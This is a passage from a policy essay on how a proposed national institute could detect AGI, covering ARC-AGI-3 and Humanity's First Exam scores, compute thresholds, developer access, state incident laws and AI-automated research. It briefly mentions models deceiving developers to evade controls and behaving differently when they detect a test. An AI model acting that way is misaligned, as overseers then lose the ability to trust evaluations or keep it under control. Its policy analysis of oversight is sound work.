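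In March 2026 another Google DeepMind group published a successor to the levels scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

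Burnell and colleagues' procedure starts with a wide range of private, independently audited tasks for each of ten faculties. Testers give the tasks to the AI system and, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty. A system above the median on all ten could match at least half of the sample in each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that result.

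This approach solves the averaging problem because a machine's profile would show that it had no memory, even if its other scores were high. But Burnell and colleagues scored no real model, and the profiles they print are hypothetical. They found that good tests were scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better existing tests were public, so the answers might have been in a model's training data. An institute using the procedure would first have to commission a large share of the tests.

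The schemes also compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine doing a legal task would be compared with people who know law. Burnell and colleagues would use secondary-school graduates in general. Most of them have never drafted a contract, so their median performance would be much easier to match.

### ARC-AGI-3

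*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests how quickly a machine learns something new. It defines an AGI as a system that could learn anything people can learn, using no more resources than they do. On this view, a model that has learned the contents of every textbook may know a great deal without being very intelligent.

The benchmark consists of 135 small games that an in-house studio designed to resemble neither existing video games nor each other. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tested them with random play to make sure luck would almost never win a level. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation made the private ones harder than these and unlike them, because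 it believes that developers' models had learned the style of its earlier puzzles. In one test, a Gemini model used the benchmark's colour code correctly although the prompt had not mentioned it.

The human comparison comes from 486 members of the public, according to *VISTA* (2026). Ten people tried each game for up to 30 minutes, and a game entered the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games therefore describes people as a group, and a typical person might well fail to finish some of them.

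The score depends on how many actions the machine takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, its score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with the ratio capped at 1.15. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't count. Later levels count more toward the total. In a game with five levels, the last contributes a third of the score, so a machine that never finishes it cannot score above 67 percent.

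In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* put the best verified result in July at 7.78 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapted one. In the adapted set-up, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep wasting moves even after they could solve the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong.

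The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard set-up, only the notes a model writes down carry over from one move to the next. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses histories that would otherwise be too long. This difference affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted set-up with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the standard set-up with maximum reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

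### Humanity's First Exam

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning in an unfamiliar setting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that prove theorems are also reliable on easy tasks. In one question, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

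The researchers, all at Google, wrote new questions in May and June 2026 and kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question that changed names or layout but not the underlying task. Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 questions in all.

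Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. The stricter score is the chance that sixteen answers are all right, four to each of the four questions in a family. The five best models had usual scores between 96 and 98 percent, but their stricter scores averaged 86 percent. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 69 percent to 19 percent.

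The drop is partly arithmetic, since small error rates add up over sixteen attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8 percent on single answers would have dropped to about 70 percent over sixteen. It scored 92.4 percent because it made nearly all its mistakes on the same few questions. Concentrated errors are better than random ones for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because a tester can find a fixed weakness and warn people about it.

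Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to help. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning.

People did worse on the benchmark than its name suggests. On the questions kept after selection, a single person was right 90.8 percent of the time, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher than that on single answers. Each person answered only the original questions, and only once, so nobody knows how people would score on sixteen answers in a row, though they would presumably make mistakes too. On a question about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. The benchmark is good evidence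 that models make odd mistakes on easy tasks, but it does not show that people are more consistent.

### How the test conditions decide the verdict

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, led both benchmarks under at least one way of scoring them. ARC Prize lists its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 100 percent, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it needed the adapted set-up to reach that score. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 percent, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Suppose an institute had to declare whether this model performs at a human level and could choose from three pass marks.

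| Test and conditions | GPT-6.2 Astra's score | Pass mark of 70% | Pass mark of 90% | Pass mark of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | 100% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 70.3% | Pass, barely | Fail | Fail |
| Humanity's First Exam, single answers | 97.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Humanity's First Exam, sixteen correct answers | 92.4% | Pass | Pass | Fail |

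An institute that required 90 percent on both tests would declare success with the adapted set-up and failure with the standard one. If it required 95 percent, the result would also depend on whether it scored single answers or consistent ones. The 92.4 percent figure has a margin of error of 4.3 points either way, so the true figure could be below 90. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam all reach 90 percent on single answers, but only GPT-6.2 Astra does so when answers must be consistent.

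A score of about 70 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to interpret by itself, because very different performances can produce it. A machine that finished every level but used 19 percent more actions than the human baseline would score about 70. One that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels but never finished the last would score 67. Most people would call the first machine roughly as capable as a human and would have doubts about the second.

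The choice of set-up can change which model comes first. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, slightly behind Astra.

There is a reasonable case for each set-up. The foundation keeps the standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI disagreed in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series,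 largely conceded the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark".

That distinction is useful for a detection body. Human players kept their memories between moves, and an institute looking for AGI wants to know what a system can do when set up properly. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like crediting a person with the intelligence of their calculator. The adapted set-up may be the fairer test of whether an ability exists, but the standard one is still useful for comparing developers.

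When a model uses custom software, its score can partly reflect the intelligence of the software's designers. Zeng and colleagues reported 99 percent on the public games in July, using models that did poorly without their software. The foundation's own trials show that such gains may not extend to other games. With software that researchers had built for a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and stayed at 0 on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a purpose-built system that ran an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The competition used different games and rules, so this score is not strictly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3. Still, an institute that looked only at scores might mistake Frieder's puzzle solver for a general intelligence.

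The foundation's definition requires human efficiency, which GPT-6 Astra achieved if efficiency is measured by the number of actions, but not if it is measured by cost. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The model was thus about 27 times as expensive as a person, though the price of running a given level of AI may fall quickly.

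An institute could avoid many disputes by publishing its test conditions, pass mark and human baseline before it tests anything. The foundation said in March that official scores would use no special software around the model, but in September it began reporting scores with and without such software side by side. The change was defensible, but a government body that changed its rules in the week of a famous result would appear to be choosing the answer. The institute would also need to report the test conditions with every score. The Next Web admits that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent in the adapted set-up with an older model's 7.8 percent in the standard one.

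### Who thinks AGI has arrived

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra's release, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Brockman had conceded at the launch that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, repeats a press report that Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term. Both men's companies profit when people believe their products have reached a historic threshold, so a claim without a test deserves little weight.

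Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued earlier, in 2023, that the language models of the day were already AGIs. They defined general intelligence by breadth, and the models could discuss almost any topic and perform a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues answered that a model also has to be reliably right. If breadth alone is enough, AGI arrived more than three years ago and already existed when Castro proposed searching for it.

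Two of DeepMind's founders think AGI is near, but they define it differently. Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, has described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, a test almost no human could pass. A machine could therefore meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

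Marcus denies that success on the ARC games proves AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model impressive but considers its robustness the main unanswered question, and he expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. His definition of AGI requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to call Astra an AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not yet show open-ended invention or superiority at most economically valuable work.

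Part of this dispute is about what words mean, and no experiment will settle that part. But Marcus and Huang also disagree about how well current models perform on messy tasks that have no single correct answer, which an institute could investigate. The existing results are mixed. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6 percent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

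Claims can also credit one system with what several did together, which AGI Society rightly warns against. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects on the economy or on safety, because those effects depend on how people adopt and use the technology. An announcement that AGI had arrived would therefore give businesses and governments little guidance on what to do next. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an institute whose main product is such an announcement would be a waste of money.

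The test results support the claim that models gain abilities unevenly. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. A year later, models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians while misreading pictures that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues found that models tend to do best on the kinds of question people find hardest. A machine that improves in this way will be far beyond people in some respects well before it equals them in others, so there will be no particular day when it becomes their equal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came to a similar view in 2024. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he says he no longer thinks of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubts that people would agree even on the year.

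Experience with contracts also suggests that AGI is hard to define. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to the arrival of AGI, but Brockman said in September 2026 that the term no longer triggered any. Both companies had good lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition, yet they evidently decided to do without one.

However, uneven progress can still be sudden. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, the best verified score rose from under 8 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September. A government that checked once a year would have missed the change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for the economy, where adoption takes time, but weaker for abilities that a single developer can use immediately, such as finding flaws in software or automating AI research.

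An institute could respond to the objection by tracking a profile of specific abilities instead of a single threshold. Morris and colleagues had already recommended focusing on "the path to AGI, not a single endpoint", and Burnell and colleagues' procedure would supply the percentiles. Each ability could then have its own warning level. For instance, a rise in the ability to learn new tasks might call for closer study, while a rise in planning and computer use together might matter more to employers. Castro asked his institute to distinguish levels of AGI, so his plan would need little change to include a profile.

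The OECD has already put a profile to practical use. Its 2026 paper on AI exposure compares what AI can do in each of the nine areas with what different occupations require (described in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*). The OECD (2026) explains in its summary that some jobs are more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision. A labour ministry can do much more with this information than it could with a single score that put AI in general 57 percent of the way to a human mind.

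A profile has drawbacks. It replaces one argument about a threshold with ten smaller ones, and each still depends on the choice of tasks, people and conditions. Journalists and ministers would also still ask whether AGI had arrived. An institute could answer them with a fixed rule, such as a score above the human median on all ten faculties at once. This rule would be stricter than an average, because strength in mathematics could not make up for poor memory. It would also be late to signal danger, since a machine could be dangerous in several ways while its weakest faculty was still below the median. The rule would therefore be suitable for public announcements, but the institute would have to rely on the separate warning levels to protect people.

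The tests would need constant replacement. Frontier models went from below 1 percent to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months, and when Kelly and colleagues published their exam, the best model was already answering 98 percent of its questions correctly on a single try. Burnell and colleagues want private tasks, fresh human samples and independent audits for each of ten faculties. Developers can't credibly audit their own products, and a one-off commission would produce tests that became obsolete within a year or so. This is a better argument for a permanent institute than the one Castro gave in 2023, when he expected a long wait for AGI.

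## How would the institute learn what developers have built?

The institute's hardest task would be to get information from developers. An AGI would first run on a developer's own computers, and the developer's staff would know about it, or at least suspect it, before anyone outside did. Without access to the system, the institute could not use even an excellent test for AGI. SETI researchers do not need such access, because any observatory with a suitable telescope can look for a signal.

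Castro's plan relies on voluntary reports and whistleblowers. An institute could also read what developers publish, estimate how much computing they use, place staff in their offices, or track how much of their research is done by AI. In general, it would learn the least about what a model can do from the sources it could use without anyone's permission.

### Public lists of projects

In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to identify every active AGI project in the world and found 45, in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the census for the same think tank in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72, in 37 countries. They went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, ran keyword searches, and looked in Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site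 where programmers share code. Readers of the first census also sent suggestions. For each project they recorded the type of institution, the country, the size, the stated goals, any military connections, any work on safety, and whether the code was public.

Most of the increase came from better searching. With the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first census had missed about a third of them. Fifty-seven of those were still active in 2020, so only 15 of the 72 projects counted that year were new. The second count is probably low too, because it relied on published information, mostly in English. Fitzgerald and colleagues call it a lower bound.

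The census did give a useful picture of the field. About half the projects belonged to private companies. Almost half were in the United States and five were in China. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research, but the researchers found no sign of a large government project. They separately listed organisations that said they were working on AGI but showed little evidence of it.

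But the list was a poor guide to which projects would succeed. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne that modelled the brain. Only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build frontier models, and Anthropic did not yet exist. An institute could repeat the census every year at little cost. It would then know which organisations to question, but not how far each had got.

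CSET, the Georgetown research centre, planned a system closer to continuous surveillance. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype "watchboard", a database that would help analysts notice and perhaps forecast events in Chinese AI. The watchboard borrows the idea of "indications and warning" from intelligence work, in which analysts decide beforehand which developments would be significant and then watch for them. The paper lists indicators and keywords for this purpose.

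The data cover people, institutions and research, and come from open sources, many of them in Chinese. The seed list has about 30 organisations, chosen for their professional standing, accomplishments, publications and declared intentions. They work on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Hannas and colleagues include all three areas because nobody knows which will lead to general AI. They also avoid the term AGI, since analysts who look for a humanlike mind could overlook a capable system that works differently.

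In one entry, the research academy of Alibaba, the e-commerce company, announced a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) in June 2021 and said it wanted to develop the world's leading AGI model. Five months later it released a model ten times as large. An analyst can learn from such announcements who is building large models and what they hope to achieve, but not how well the models work. Companies also have reasons to boast about size. Hannas and colleagues admit that they may have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

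A watchboard would be most valuable to an American institute for monitoring China, the case CSET chose, because American law cannot compel Chinese laboratories to answer questions.

### Training compute

A large training run is harder to hide than a good idea, because it needs a great many chips and a great deal of electricity. Engineers estimate its size with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

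Word-pieces are the words and fragments of words that make up the training text. For each word-piece, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) word-pieces of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is 20 percent above the threshold of 10^26 in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the developer needs about 35,000 chips for 100 days. Suppliers of chips, power and cloud computing would all know that a large project was under way.

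A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of text before training, so it can tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold. But the threshold is set in training compute, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's overall capability in terms of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If better methods triple what a developer gets from each operation, it can match the model in the example with 4 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold.

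Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word-piece, and the rule of thumb then applies only to the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A published parameter count such as Alibaba's is therefore not enough to work out how much computing a developer used.

Computing done after training weakens the threshold further. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each word-piece it produces, so a million word-pieces of reasoning from the trillion-parameter model take 2 × 10^18 operations, one sixty-millionth of the number used to train it. A developer could run the model a thousand times longer on a hard problem without changing the training figure. The set-up also affects performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

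A company's total computing use can also hide shifts of work between models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), early evidence on 7 August suggested that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving work to other models. An inspector who measured only total computing use would have seen almost nothing unusual that week.

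An institute could still use a compute threshold to decide which developers to question first. It would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, and it could not assume that a model below it was safe or that a model above it was generally intelligent.

### Access to models and records

Testers learn most when they can use a model before its release and see the developer's own records. CAISSI and UK AISI test some frontier models by agreement, and S. 2938 would compel developers to hand over models and data. The White House also has a voluntary scheme, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had completed the framework in August but not published it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped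 companies from sharing models with other governments.

Tests tied to a model's release can also come late. OpenAI was already using Astra internally in July but didn't release it to the public until September. On 6 October OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from a model it had kept in-house, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Outsiders learned what that model could do when OpenAI chose to publish its output.

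Developers will probably have more reason to keep their most capable models internal as AI improves. A model that is very good at AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and releasing it would show competitors what is possible. An institute that tested models only in the weeks before a launch could therefore miss the first AGI. It would need a right of access to models from training or from their first internal use.

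The best recent example of access by agreement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR (2026) had already reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models. In August it began a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

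METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The central measurement, from Anthropic's own combined index of benchmarks, was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but was far from sure. The study had no control group, and gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

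Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason, because an institute that published every company's best methods would speed up the AI development it was supposed to monitor. But METR could disclose the redactions only because its terms of access gave it that right. A public institute would need at least the same right, preferably in law.

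A dispute over one sentence in an Anthropic report shows how much the difference between private and public information can matter. The public version, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

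The number two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning level. Under the company's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has now passed the "dramatic" level. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently" do so.

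A national institute would face the same kind of borderline case when it applied its own detection threshold. With only the public report, it would have recorded a figure below two and investigated no further, whereas with the private version it would have known that the question was open. Even complete access would leave some uncertainty, because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

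### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some of what they know. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the laws' three subjects.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, making Illinois the first state to do so,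 as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These deadlines are short enough for an institute to learn of an accident while the information is still useful. But California's definition of a critical incident covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls. If a model could match people at nearly every cognitive task but caused no such event, its developer would have no incident to report. The Illinois audits might come closer to detecting such a model, since an auditor can examine a company in which nothing has gone wrong, but only if the audits cover capabilities as well as compliance.

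California also requires the largest developers to submit regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few existing requirements that cover unreleased models. However, developers write the summaries themselves, and a summary of risk doesn't measure what a model can do.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it lets public bodies check what they say. The report describes the law as a way to collect evidence while acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. It adds that California still needs more capacity for evaluation, must ensure it receives enough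 information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but its main protections are for those whose job is to assess or manage critical risks. An engineer on another team may be the first to notice that a model has learned to do almost anything, and the company might prefer to keep that result quiet even if it is neither illegal nor plainly dangerous. If Congress wanted an institute to receive such reports, it would have to protect disclosures about capability and set up a secure channel so that employees could report without leaking trade secrets to the press.

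Even then, tips would reach the institute irregularly. Employees who are happy and hold valuable shares in their company may send none, so a lack of tips would be weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

### How much AI research AI does

Developers have recently started to publish a different kind of evidence, about how much of the work of building new models their existing models can do. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

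In a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at three-quarters of those that involved complex code for running models.

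That unevenness makes the overall success rate hard to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated between March and October. If they had given agents only those two kinds of work, and checking training runs had grown from a tenth of the tasks to two-fifths, the overall success rate would have risen from 30 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. The agents almost certainly did improve, but we can't tell how much from the overall rate.

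The method also adds some uncertainty. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether a task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed to do it, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. People had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Other figures measure how much researchers use AI. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. An institute could collect such numbers easily, but an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery. Researchers interviewed for the November report still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind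 GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents' move from carrying out ideas to helping produce them may deserve more of an institute's attention than the amount of computing they use.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work its model Claude leads. It estimates that this share was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights each task by the time it would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26 percent is a share of all work, while OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on work that researchers chose to delegate, so the higher figure does not show that OpenAI is ahead.

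Staff surveys are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report. Earlier METR research also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

An institute with several imperfect measures could at least check whether they agree, as Cotra does for Anthropic. Progress depends on both computing and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and computing grows at its old pace, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress; Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up, then squares it because better methods depend on experiments that need computing as well as on researchers' labour. This implies that AI has made researchers four to nine times as productive,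 which she raises to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The agreement is interesting, but the calculation rests on a very simple model, and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

Outsiders can measure some of what developers have built without any company's help. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 7,524 code changes to Codex. Three AI models each estimated how long every change would have taken a person, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. This method works only on published code, and developers keep most of their important code private. Outsiders can also test models on sale. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* that the abilities useful in AI research are becoming harder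 to measure as they improve.

Several proposals would require developers to publish information that they now publish voluntarily. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September senators moved to impose disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, would enforce. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Whitesides's bill would ask for similar information, but only from developers that sign a voluntary testing agreement. A general disclosure requirement would close this loophole, which is the bill's largest.

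OpenAI says it also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Its support makes such a law more likely, though a company that already publishes these figures would find the requirement easier to meet than its rivals. If each developer could choose its own definitions of "task", "success" and "intervention", the institute would receive numbers it could not compare. And if a high number triggered restrictions, developers would have a reason to delegate harder tasks or count more of them as failures. The institute would need to write the definitions itself and have the right to examine a sample of the underlying records.

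## What should happen after a positive finding?

If the institute had the access it needs and one of its tests indicated that a developer's newest model met the detection threshold, it would follow the post-detection protocol, which Castro did not draft. The protocol would set out who repeats the test, whom they tell and in what order, who may announce the result, and what to do about the machine.

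People will find it easier to agree on rules before they know whom the rules will hurt. After a positive test, the developer may want to boast or to keep quiet, and officials may want to hide a military advantage. Investors also have a lot at stake. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Anyone who learned of a finding about its models before the public did could profit by trading on it, so a protocol should bar the people who do the checking from trading.

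### The SETI declaration of principles

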